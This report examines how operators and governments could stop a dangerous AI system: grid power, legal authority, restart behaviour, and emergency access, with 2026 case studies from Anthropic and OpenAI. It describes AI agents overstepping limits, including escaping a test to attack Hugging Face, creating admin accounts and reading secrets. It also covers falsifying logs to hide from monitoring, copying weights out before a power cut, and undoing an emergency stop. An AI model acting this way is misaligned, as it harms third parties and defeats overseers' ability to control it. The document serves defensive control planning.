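The paper describes a moderately capable system on identifiable machines, rather than a threat to civilisation, in which officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. A developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which fine-tunes it for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent in a colocation data centre, a building that rents out space and power. The licence gives the developer no control over the agent or its hardware, so the developer can't shut it down.

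Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list of what to revoke. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders. It also falsifies the logs it sends to the firm, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

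Revoking credentials and asking the developer could plausibly both fail in this case, but it is a less convincing argument for cutting grid power. The machines sit in a known building, and a cooperative operator could open the breakers to those racks within minutes. Cutting grid power would help only if the operator refused, didn't respond or was compromised, and even then the building's generators would start. Colgan and colleagues largely accept this. They think the realistic way to compel a shutdown is through the courts, and call disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop".

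#### What could defeat an order

The paper identifies five reasons an order to cut the power could fail. These include the difficulty of finding the machines running the agent, backup power on the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. In the Virginia transfers, the data centres kept running in this way after disconnecting themselves from the grid.

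They also acknowledge that a power cut is unlikely to work on an agent that can set itself up elsewhere before anyone detects it and issues an order. Sending a terabyte of weights over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes at least 80 seconds, so an agent at a site with 5 minutes of battery power could send out three copies even if the generators never started. The agent would need access to the weights, a fast connection and somewhere to send the copies, all of which a company can restrict in advance.

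### Who could order a utility to cut the power?

The obstacle is mainly legal, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026). The people who wrote the laws governing the grid did not anticipate that software in one building might harm people thousands of miles away and require an immediate disconnection. Utilities can typically cut off customers for reasons such as unpaid bills or dangerous wiring, but not normally for what their computers are running. A court could order a disconnection, but the agent might copy itself elsewhere before the order took effect.

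The best-known federal emergency power is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Energy Department order temporary connections and the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity. Congress wrote it to keep electricity flowing, so using it to cut off a customer would be hard to justify. Section 215A lets the department issue orders to protect the grid after the president declares a grid security emergency, which can include a cyberattack. An AI system's attack on the grid might qualify, but an attack on hospitals probably wouldn't.

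Recent disputes over coal plants suggest how courts might treat a novel use of these powers. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has used authority meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old plants. In September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down an order that had kept a Michigan plant open (Heatmap, *Court Strikes Down Trump's Coal Plant 'Emergency' Order*, 2026). The Department of Energy nevertheless issued a seventh order for the plant in November (Walton, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*, 2026).

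The ruling is a warning to officials who might stretch an emergency power to reach an AI system. But the seventh order shows that an administration can keep acting after it loses in court. In a real emergency, a utility might well comply with a doubtful order and leave the legal dispute for later. Colgan and colleagues' conclusion concerns what officials could do lawfully, so it doesn't rule out such compliance, but it does mean that nobody should base a safety plan on it.

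When the US Energy Department has intervened in data centres' power supply, the servers have kept running. During a heatwave in July 2026, it told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). *Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency Energy Backups* (Kenney, 2026) describes the order as permission rather than an instruction. Either way, the order was meant to free up electricity for other customers.

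Parts of the government might also oppose a shutdown. DiGangi (2026) reports in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* that the Defense Department has called an xAI data centre powered by gas turbines critical to national security. Departments would presumably argue over an order to cut the power there, at a time when minutes mattered.

Colgan and colleagues object that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. This is a little unfair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which lists technical capabilities, but the criticism holds for the data centre's operator and the utility, because the bill's emergency orders wouldn't apply to them.

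### Does Texas SB 6 reach backup power?

A 2025 Texas law, *S.B. No. 6*, allows large electricity users to be disconnected in a grid emergency, but it covers backup power only to have customers switch it on. The state's main grid operator, ERCOT, must first use all its other available services except those that stabilise the grid's frequency. It may then direct a utility to make a large customer "either deploy the customer's on-site backup generating facilities or curtail load".

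A data centre could therefore comply by starting its generators and keep every server running. COMPASS (2025), a policy summary from the University of Texas, explains that the rule applies to backup generation that can meet at least half of a site's demand and can't export power to the grid. Environmental limits on the generators still apply.

A separate provision covers firm load shed, the deliberate blackouts grid operators use to prevent a wider collapse. According to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, large non-critical users connected at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025 must be open to curtailment during these blackouts. That would interrupt a new data centre's grid supply, but its own backup could then take over.

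Both provisions depend on a shortage of electricity, so Texas officials couldn't use them against a dangerous model when the grid had power to spare. They also apply to very large users, generally those with a demand of at least 75 megawatts. The example cluster's demand of 100 kilowatts is 750 times smaller, so it would matter to ERCOT only as part of a much bigger site.

SB 6 is still a useful precedent because it makes utilities and data centres prepare for disconnection at short notice. Similar measures may be harder to introduce elsewhere. *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026), an article in a partisan magazine, reports that in October 2026 federal regulators rejected a plan to give data centres more responsibility during shortages.

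### When is a data centre easy to shut down?

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) is more optimistic about shutdown than the Brown paper. It was written by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. They write that shutting down AI systems is "relatively technically straightforward" if the systems are contained in data centres.

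The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions. Barnett and colleagues ask what is technically possible for governments that have prepared for a halt and know where the AI chips are. Such a government can send people into a data centre to turn off the power, including the generators. Colgan and colleagues ask what US officials could do under present law when the firms involved don't cooperate. In that case, the officials have no quick legal way to enter the building or to cut both the grid supply and the generators.

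Much therefore depends on preparation. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or installing controls in them, including kill switches for chips. They consider chips that securely report their own location far less ready. They also warn that finding the hardware a rogue system is running on could be very difficult or effectively impossible, which matches one of the failure modes in the Brown paper.

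The assumption that the system is contained is the hardest to meet. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. Barnett and colleagues doubt that a shutdown would be feasible at all if copies had spread to personal computers. They suggest research into cyberweapons, electromagnetic pulses that disable electronics over a wide area, and shutting down parts of the electrical grid.

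In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined several extreme measures, including a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and a shutdown of the global internet, and doubted that they would be reliable. They would also do so much harm to hospitals, water supplies and everything else that needs electronics that cutting the power on this scale would no longer be a useful safety measure.

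### When the power comes back

A power cut does not change the desired state. Suppose the building that houses the example's first cluster loses all power, including battery backup, and power returns two hours later. A firmware setting determines whether each server stays off or starts automatically, and operators who want a quick recovery choose automatic start. The operating system then boots and starts the kubelet, which queries the API server for the pods assigned to its node.

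If the company runs its own control plane in the same building, the control plane restarts too and reads the desired state from its database, which still specifies 40 copies. The model servers start, load the weights from storage and begin taking requests, perhaps 15 to 30 minutes after the power returns. Training jobs can resume too, and nobody has to issue a command.

The company can keep the AI system from restarting when power returns if it controls the order in which machines start. It should leave the GPU nodes off, start only the control plane, set the system's number of copies to zero and block new pods, and then restore power to the nodes. Changing the Git repository during the outage also helps, but some copies may start before the Git tool's first check.

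A hosted control plane makes the job easier because it usually runs on the provider's machines and may stay up during the power cut. The operator can then set the replica count to zero while the ten nodes are off. When the nodes restart, their kubelets don't run the old pods, because those pods are marked for deletion.

The company still has to stop the second cluster and any agents outside the building separately.

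Restoring power carelessly can do more damage than losing it. In May 2017, British Airways lost power at a data centre near Heathrow, which disrupted travel for about 75,000 passengers. Willie Walsh, then chief executive of the airline's parent company, said an engineer had disconnected the supply and that the major damage came from reconnecting it in an uncontrolled way.

Electricians use a latched stop at this layer. Under US workplace safety rules, workers who service dangerous equipment lock its power switch in the off position and attach a tag with their name, and normally only the person who fitted a lock may remove it. Padlocks on the breakers that feed the example's ten nodes would keep those machines off even if power returned or someone sent a mistaken command. If the cloud provider fits the locks, it and the company need to agree beforehand on who may remove them, because the technician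 who fitted them may be off duty when the investigation ends.

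## What has happened when AI systems had to be stopped?

Two emergencies in the summer of 2026 are publicly documented almost hour by hour. In June, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models after an order from the US government. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI each shut down part of a runaway test before either company realized they were dealing with the same event.

### June 2026: Anthropic withdraws two models

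Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told officials on the evening of 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the next day. An Anthropic source gave the well-known figure of 90 minutes, saying that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and set that deadline for taking both models down. An official said that the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

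The written order came later. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In *13th June 2026*, the software developer Willison (2026) published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening to find out when it would stop answering.

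| Eastern time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| Morning | Officials ask Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success |
| 1:00 p.m. | The government phones and sets a 90-minute deadline |
| 2:30 p.m. | The deadline passes |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written order |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| 9:58 p.m. | Fable 5 answers Willison's script for the last time |
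| 9:59 p.m. | Anthropic's API refuses the next request |

Willison lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after the written order and about nine hours after the phone call, so the withdrawal took longer than the 90 minutes demanded. These figures don't measure how fast Anthropic can switch off a model, because its executives spent part of that time arguing with the administration.

#### What Anthropic switched off

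Anthropic cut off access, the mildest of the five meanings of "stopped". Willison's script received an error message that Fable 5 was not available, with a suggestion to use Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic had stopped accepting requests for one model. It hadn't revoked Willison's key or taken the whole service down, since the API was still working and hadn't rejected the key. This kind of stop acts on the route between the user and the workload, in front of the five layers.

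Anthropic hasn't said whether it also shut down the model servers. It probably kept some running, because it spent the next two weeks developing a new safeguard for Fable 5, and government researchers tested the old and new safeguards.

Willison's log covers only short, new requests. AWS (2026) had advertised Fable 5 as able to work for long periods without intervention, and the log can't show when tasks already under way ended. A customer's agent could also have followed the advice in the error message and continued with Opus 4.8.

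#### Why Anthropic couldn't stop only some users

The order applied to people of certain nationalities and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Axios reports that Anthropic was already keeping the models from foreign adversaries. A company can do much of that by blocking access from certain countries, but this doesn't identify a French engineer working in Texas.

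Anthropic could stop individual models while keeping all its others available, but it couldn't suspend users by nationality because it had never recorded that information. The AI Kill Switch Act's requirement to be able to suspend particular users wouldn't have solved this problem unless account records already included nationality. The broader stop also cut off US organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems.

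#### The partner clouds

Customers could reach Fable 5 through AWS using either Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic ran, or Amazon Bedrock, which AWS ran. Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke access on Bedrock. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of AWS's status notice, records the request to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions", and Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* carried the same announcement.

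AWS posted the notice about half an hour before Willison lost direct access, so the extra step doesn't seem to have delayed the withdrawal. But the notice announces a request and doesn't record when the last Bedrock customer lost access to the model. Google Cloud and Microsoft also offered Fable 5, but Anthropic's statements don't give a cut-off time for either.

Other companies build products on these models and resell them, so a stop can also fail at those companies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised its clients to find out whether a supplier could keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the client stepped in. It also advised them to record when access ended and which model replaced the suspended one.

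#### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic complied with the order but called it a misunderstanding. As the company understood it, the bypass consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same flaws, and that a standard this strict would halt almost all new releases across the industry.

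Anthropic's later tests supported the technical part of this. Amazon's report contained one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

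A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for being overconfident and said that fixing the problem or pausing access would have avoided the order. Perez notes that the government has never published the directive or stated its legal basis, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. Anthropic's case is persuasive for this bypass but weaker as a general argument, because officials who suspect a serious flaw may have to act before anyone has spent two weeks testing it.

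#### How access came back

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, when the government approved it for a set of US organisations on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own products on 1 July. Anthropic promised to restore Fable 5 on the partner clouds as quickly as possible, and the Japanese IT company Classmethod had it working on Amazon Bedrock the same day (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026).

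Anthropic could therefore restart selectively even though it hadn't been able to stop selectively. This was probably because Mythos 5's few users were all known organisations that the government could approve by name, while Fable 5 was open to the public.

Before the models came back online, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. It isn't clear whether the classifier met a test that the government had set or just gave both sides a way to end the standoff. Bove (2026) describes the outcome as "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

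The withdrawal lasted more than 18 days, and no software restored the public service during that time. The withdrawal worked like a latched stop, except that a legal order kept it in place and the government decided when to lift it.

### July 2026: OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face

Agents reached Hugging Face's production systems during an OpenAI test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards for the test. About 1,200 agents were in contact with one another, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to an independent investigation that Perez cites.

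Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI (2026) published a first statement on 21 July. Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The time of the last action at Hugging Face comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes Hugging Face's reconstruction.

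| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI; on-call staff link the activity to the test and advise that they needn't stop it |
| 5 July | Responders find that an intruder has administrator control of an internal service; OpenAI takes it offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents are on the public internet |
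| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The agents' last action at Hugging Face, after its staff cut network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to check whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
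| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the test to the attack on Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Staff report that every workload using the research model's family is shut down |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from that family |

#### Hugging Face's stop

Hugging Face could stop the attack without knowing who was behind it, because it controlled the machines under attack. It cut network access, removed the intruder's programs, rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened the admission controls on its clusters. According to SANS Institute's *SEC536*, the company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure.

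By then, the attack on the production systems had lasted about 58 hours, over a weekend. According to noze, several security tools had raised alarms, but nobody gave them enough priority or connected them during the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face's investigators also had trouble using AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Safeguards on the commercial models they tried first blocked their requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. A company that expects to use AI in an emergency should check beforehand that the model will process this kind of material.

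Cutting the connection ended the attack on Hugging Face, but it couldn't stop a model server at OpenAI. Hugging Face knew about the attack but had no means of stopping the agents. OpenAI, which could have stopped them, didn't know about the attack and kept running the same kind of test for another six days.

#### OpenAI's stop

On 19 July, OpenAI's responders took 5 hours and 34 minutes from the alert to begin stopping the test runs. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account. Responders deleted that account more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs.

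Ending the runs didn't remove everything the agents had left behind. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six pods and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They also blocked the test from starting again, cut off outbound connections for that research environment and began to rebuild the compromised cluster. Shutting down the pods and blocking a restart resembles the advice for Kubernetes to set the number of copies to zero and then block new pods, although OpenAI did this to an internal test that no customers relied on.

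The version found on 29 July, six days after staff had reported everything shut down, is a real case like the engineer's forgotten test copy in the example deployment. OpenAI describes this version as a checkpoint with little traffic, which is probably why nobody had noticed it. OpenAI had also stopped all training and inference for the main research model and its derivatives on 25 July. It encrypted the weights and moved them to restricted storage instead of deleting them.

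#### How OpenAI traced the attack

OpenAI linked the two incidents almost by accident. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's realisation that the two incidents were the same to this reply. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account during its investigation.

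This was four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure and a week after Hugging Face had ended the attack. OpenAI's first statement accurately says that its security team discovered the anomalous activity internally, but the technical report shows that the alert came six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

#### The earlier chances to stop

OpenAI had at least two earlier opportunities to intervene. An internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, and the 27 June alert led staff to the right test. They let it continue, which is more understandable than it seems in hindsight, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking. Nobody had defined in advance which behaviour would mean the test had gone too far.

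The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. OpenAI had found an intruder with administrator rights, rebuilt the affected service and closed the weaknesses it knew about. But the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood how the agents were working together, and within about a day of the restart agents were on the public internet again. OpenAI relied on its own judgement to resume the tests after two days, whereas Anthropic's models came back only after outside researchers had tested the fix.

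OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It plans to define which behaviours require escalation, who may pause or end an activity, and who must approve resuming it.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez tried to answer this with a much larger set of cases. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded about 1,400 incidents of AI harm using rules he had fixed in advance, and he kept 1,213 of them. The analysis found no stop in about 970 of these, or roughly 80%.

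Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, cases of informational, economic or societal harm mostly lacked authority or some other institutional element, while cases of physical harm mostly lacked the technical means. On the counts given earlier, the technical means was missing in 86% of the 35 cases involving autonomous systems and 13% of the 538 others.

The difference is large, but it depends on the unreliable classification by autonomy. If 25 of the 467 cases that lacked authority (about 5%) had really involved autonomous systems, the autonomous group would have been evenly split, 30 to 30.

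The 80% figure is better read as a description of reported harm than as the chance that a dangerous system will keep running. Incident collections contain harm that somebody reported, so they will tend to miss dangerous systems that an operator stopped in time. A report written soon after an incident may also leave out a later stop. Using two models as coders guards against the quirks of one, but both could misread the same vague report in the same way. The counts of what was missing cover at most 573 incidents, well short of the roughly 970 without a stop.

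The July incident suggests another limitation. On 27 June OpenAI had both the authority and the means to stop its own test, but its staff decided against it because they had no reason to think it necessary. Classifying cases only by whether authority or means was missing would leave this one out. Perez's theory can include it because it treats the evidence that justifies a stop separately from authority and means.

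### Which layers have these cases tested?

The two cases tested the upper layers, and mostly in easy conditions.

| Where the stop acted | Anthropic, June | Hugging Face, July | OpenAI, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and network | Refused requests for two models | Cut network access | Blocked outbound connections |
| Workload | Nothing reported | Removed the agents' programs | Stopped the test runs and blocked new ones |
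| Node | Nothing reported | Rebuilt compromised nodes | Reinstalled compromised nodes |
| Credential | Left at least some customers' keys working for other models | Replaced stolen credentials | Revoked credentials and removed accounts |
| Cloud account | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |
| Power | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |

Cutting off access has the best evidence of any shutdown method. Anthropic cut off access to a model that it says had reached hundreds of millions of people. At least one partner cloud took part, and access stayed off until the government allowed the models back. Shutdown at the credential and node layers had a harder test in July, because the agents had created their own accounts and responders had to find them all.

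Neither case shows a company shutting down every server behind a busy public model and preventing its own autoscaler, Git tool and standby cluster from bringing the model back. OpenAI's shutdown came closest, but even with no customers involved, it took ten days from the alert on 19 July to the shutdown of the last known copy. Neither case shows what customers' agents did with work they had already queued when the model was shut down, so there is also little public evidence about effects that appear after a shutdown.

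The public evidence described earlier about cloud accounts and electrical power comes mainly from accidents, such as Google's mistaken suspension of Railway and the switch to backup supplies at data centres in Virginia. Nobody in those events was trying to stop a dangerous model or keep one running.

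## How do operators regain control when normal access fails?

Stopping a service requires somebody who can sign in and has permission to give the command. In an emergency there may be no such person, because most engineers at a well-run company don't have permission to stop everything, and the system that checks their identity may be down. The usual remedy is break-glass access, named after fire alarms behind glass. The company prepares this way in ahead of time, keeps it out of daily use and logs every use.

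### Why engineers can't normally stop everything

Companies limit their engineers' permissions because people make mistakes and attackers steal credentials. In the chapter *Design for Least Privilege*, Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues ask how many of the commands staff type during an outage are one typo away from making it worse. An engineer with permission to stop all 40 copies of a model could do so by accident.

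Most Google staff have no permanent access to production services. According to Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* (2024), they request temporary rights, which a second person must approve and which typically expire in less than a day. Routine work goes through programs that accept only a fixed set of commands. Risky commands, which include shutting down a service, need a second person's approval, so Google's ordinary controls also slow an emergency stop.

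### Preparing emergency accounts

Many companies use single sign-on, in which one system, the identity provider, checks employees' identities for many services. If the identity provider fails, administrators can't sign in, so Microsoft, Google Cloud and AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* recommend emergency accounts that don't depend on it.

| | Microsoft | AWS | Google Cloud |
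|---|---|---|---|
| How many | At least 2 accounts | 1 separate AWS account, with as few users as possible | 2 to 5 users |
| Second proof of identity | Passkey or certificate, unlike the one administrators normally use | A device for each user, or several for a shared root user | At least 2 hardware keys per user |
| Alerts | Every use | Activity outside a declared emergency | Any sign-in, failed sign-in or password change |
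| Tests | At least every 90 days | Periodically, during incident drills | No interval given |

A hardware key is a small device that proves its holder's identity cryptographically. Microsoft suggests keeping these keys in fireproof safes in separate places. Google recommends storing passwords physically rather than in a password manager, and keeping them apart from the keys. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) recounts how a company-wide announcement in September 2012 set off a chain of failures in Google's internal password manager, and how the recovery eventually required a power drill. AWS suggests a software vault for the root user's password, which is reasonable only if staff can open the vault without single sign-on.

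Ordinary security measures can disable an emergency account. A clean-up script may delete it because nobody has used it for months, and a rule against unusual sign-ins may block it. Microsoft advises exempting emergency accounts from both and keeping their rights permanently active. Otherwise, every administrator may need approval to activate their rights, with no active administrator left to give it.

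AWS recommends creating the emergency roles beforehand in every account that staff might need to reach, because the service that creates roles may be unavailable during an outage. A policy should prevent anyone in those accounts from changing or deleting the roles. In the example deployment, each role also needs administrator rights inside Kubernetes, because permission to manage an AWS account doesn't automatically include permission to change the number of copies Kubernetes runs.

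### Using and withdrawing emergency rights

A company should write down what counts as an emergency and how to confirm it. AWS gives the example of checking that both the main and the standby identity provider are down. AWS also notes that if each emergency administrator has a separate user, the logs show who signed in. With a shared account, investigators have to work out who signed in from the record of who took the password or opened the safe.

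Microsoft recommends reviewing each use of emergency access to determine whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and whether the person's actions matched the purpose. The logs may not contain enough information to determine this. Barrett and colleagues warn that a record of someone opening a command session doesn't show what they did in it, and that a knowledgeable insider can evade many tools that record commands. A prepared script that can only stop the model would leave a much clearer record.

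Google's temporary rights expire by themselves, but after using a permanently active account, staff have to end their sessions, return the keys to the safe and replace any password that somebody has read. Microsoft also recommends changing the safe's combination regularly and whenever someone who knows it leaves.

### When the emergency route depends on what has failed

An emergency route is useless if it relies on the system that is down. This fault, known as circular dependence, can be hard to spot. In AWS's *Emergency failover process*, staff request access by email or Slack and then sign in through the company's own identity provider. That works when only AWS's sign-in service has failed, but not when the identity provider has failed too.

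#### Facebook, October 2021

Facebook's outage began at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern time on 4 October 2021, according to the network monitoring company Kentik, cited by Communications of the ACM. Facebook (2021) explains that a maintenance command meant to assess the capacity of the backbone network linking its data centres disconnected them all. A program that should have blocked the command had a bug. Facebook's name servers, which translate web addresses into numerical ones, disconnected from the internet because they could no longer reach the data centres. Many of the tools engineers used to fix outages depended on those name servers.

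Large operators often have a separate management network, or out-of-band network, that lets administrators reach the equipment when the main network fails. Facebook's was also down, so engineers had to travel to the data centres, where security measures against intruders delayed them further.

Facebook's outage lasted more than six hours, during which responders couldn't reach any internal systems (Meta, 2023). When the network returned, some monitoring systems received 4 to 10 times their usual peak load and worked poorly for several more hours. An operator who regained access at that point could have sent a stop command but might have struggled to confirm that it had worked.

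Facebook judged that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery. That tradeoff makes sense for an outage, but it is less convincing if a dangerous program is running in the data centers, since losing the network doesn't stop the servers.

Meta later considered hosting monitoring outside its own infrastructure but decided against it. Moving all its monitoring systems to another company's machines would have cost too much. A smaller backup system there would have been unfamiliar to engineers, and it was hard to know in advance which data it should hold. These objections matter less for an emergency stop, which needs only a few commands and a way to check the result, both of which staff can practise.

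#### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that protects websites and speeds up their traffic. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) gives the company's timeline.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare changes the permissions in a database, which starts to produce faulty configuration files |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic begins to fail |
| 11:30 to 13:10 | Customers without an open session have trouble logging in to Cloudflare's dashboard |
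| 13:05 | Staff route two internal services around the fault |
| 14:24 | Staff stop the creation and distribution of new files |
| 14:30 | A correct file is in place, and most traffic recovers |
| 14:40 to 15:30 | A backlog of login attempts overloads the dashboard |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

The dashboard's login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots. Turnstile had failed along with the network, so customers couldn't log in to change the settings that might have helped them. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that security systems also kept the company's staff from the tools they needed, and that some internal systems were unavailable because they depended on others that had failed.

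An outage the previous June had already exposed the weakness. Cloudflare (2025) reported that password logins failed because of Turnstile, Google logins because of a data store, and single sign-on because of a third Cloudflare product. All three login methods relied on something affected by the same outage, so having alternatives didn't help. Cloudflare's API kept working in June, so customers who had already created a token could still get access.

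Cloudflare has since built backup authorisation routes for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April 2026. It had concluded that too few people, only a handful, could use the earlier emergency routes. Barrett and colleagues advise restricting emergency access tightly, generally to the team responsible for keeping the system running. A company can do both by training a large team but giving each person only the rights needed for a particular emergency.

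#### A lockout at an AI company

An emergency account wouldn't have been enough in OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) describes how a new monitoring program overloaded the Kubernetes API servers in most of its large clusters. Engineers identified the cause at 3:16 p.m. Pacific time, but they could remove the program only through those API servers, which were too busy to respond. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 p.m. and the last at 7:38 p.m.

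Engineers regained control by shrinking clusters, adding API servers and blocking network access to the administrative interface to stop more resource-intensive requests. OpenAI promised to build emergency access that would work in any circumstances. During those 80 minutes, an operator might have been unable to scale a model to zero even with valid credentials. An emergency plan therefore needs a second way to stop a model, such as shutting down the machines through the cloud provider.

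### Should one person be able to act alone?

Requiring two people causes delay. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents read 956 secrets in about five and a half hours. At that average rate, they could have read almost 30 more during a ten-minute wait for a second person.

Two-person approval gives better protection against misuse and mistakes. Google Cloud's *Authentication and authorization guidelines* recommend it for sensitive administrative actions, partly because an attacker with one administrator's account could otherwise lock out the rest. But Barrett and colleagues note that an engineer may not dare to refuse a manager's request, and that an attacker who can break into one company computer can often break into the approver's too.

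Absent approvers are easier to deal with. Suppose each person on call answers within five minutes 90% of the time. If a responder needs approval from one particular colleague, both are available 81% of the time. If any of three colleagues can approve, the figure is just under 90%, almost the same as for one person acting alone. But this assumes that people miss calls independently, and an outage that disables the company's phone system could make all of them unreachable. AWS recommends backup approvers and a process that works outside business hours.

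Google requires a second person even for emergency access to its most important services, except during a lockout. One person can then use keys stored offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and Google records the whole session.

The best compromise for an AI service is probably to let one person stop the model, using a role that can do nothing else, since a mistaken stop can usually be reversed. Full administrator rights or a restart would require two people, because a mistaken restart could repeat the harm. If hospitals depend on the model, a mistaken stop could also hurt people, so the company may want to require two people to stop it as well, but let one act alone after a short, fixed wait.

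### Keeping emergency rights away from the AI

Some companies may let an AI agent administer the cluster that runs their models. If that agent held the emergency rights, it could restart the service, remove the operators' accounts or switch off the alerts. Even without a hostile motive, an agent instructed to keep the service healthy might treat an emergency stop as an outage and repair it.

Google Cloud advises against automating password changes for emergency users because the script would need the highest administrator rights, making it an attractive target. Giving an agent those rights would be riskier still, because an agent reads text from many sources and may follow instructions hidden in it. The agents in the July incident had already created their own administrator accounts.

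An agent can't take a hardware key out of a safe, but if it controls a workstation, it may be able to use a session someone has opened there. Microsoft recommends a designated, secure workstation for emergency access, and no agent should run on it. An agent also shouldn't serve as the second approver or have any rights in the AWS organisation's management account, where the policies that protect the emergency roles don't apply. Staff must be able to revoke the workload's credentials without invalidating the emergency credentials.

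The shutdown procedure shouldn't depend on the model either. If engineers normally manage the clusters through an assistant that runs on the same model, they will lose the assistant partway through. They need to be able to finish with ordinary commands.

### Making an emergency change hold

Automatic restoration can undo a change made with emergency rights as easily as any other change. During Cloudflare's outage, a database query generated a new configuration file every five minutes. At first only some of the files were faulty, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Staff stopped the process that generated the files before inserting a good one by hand. Otherwise, a faulty file could have replaced it within five minutes. Similarly, if an operator manually sets the number of running copies to zero, a tool that keeps that number matched to a value in Git can overwrite the change.

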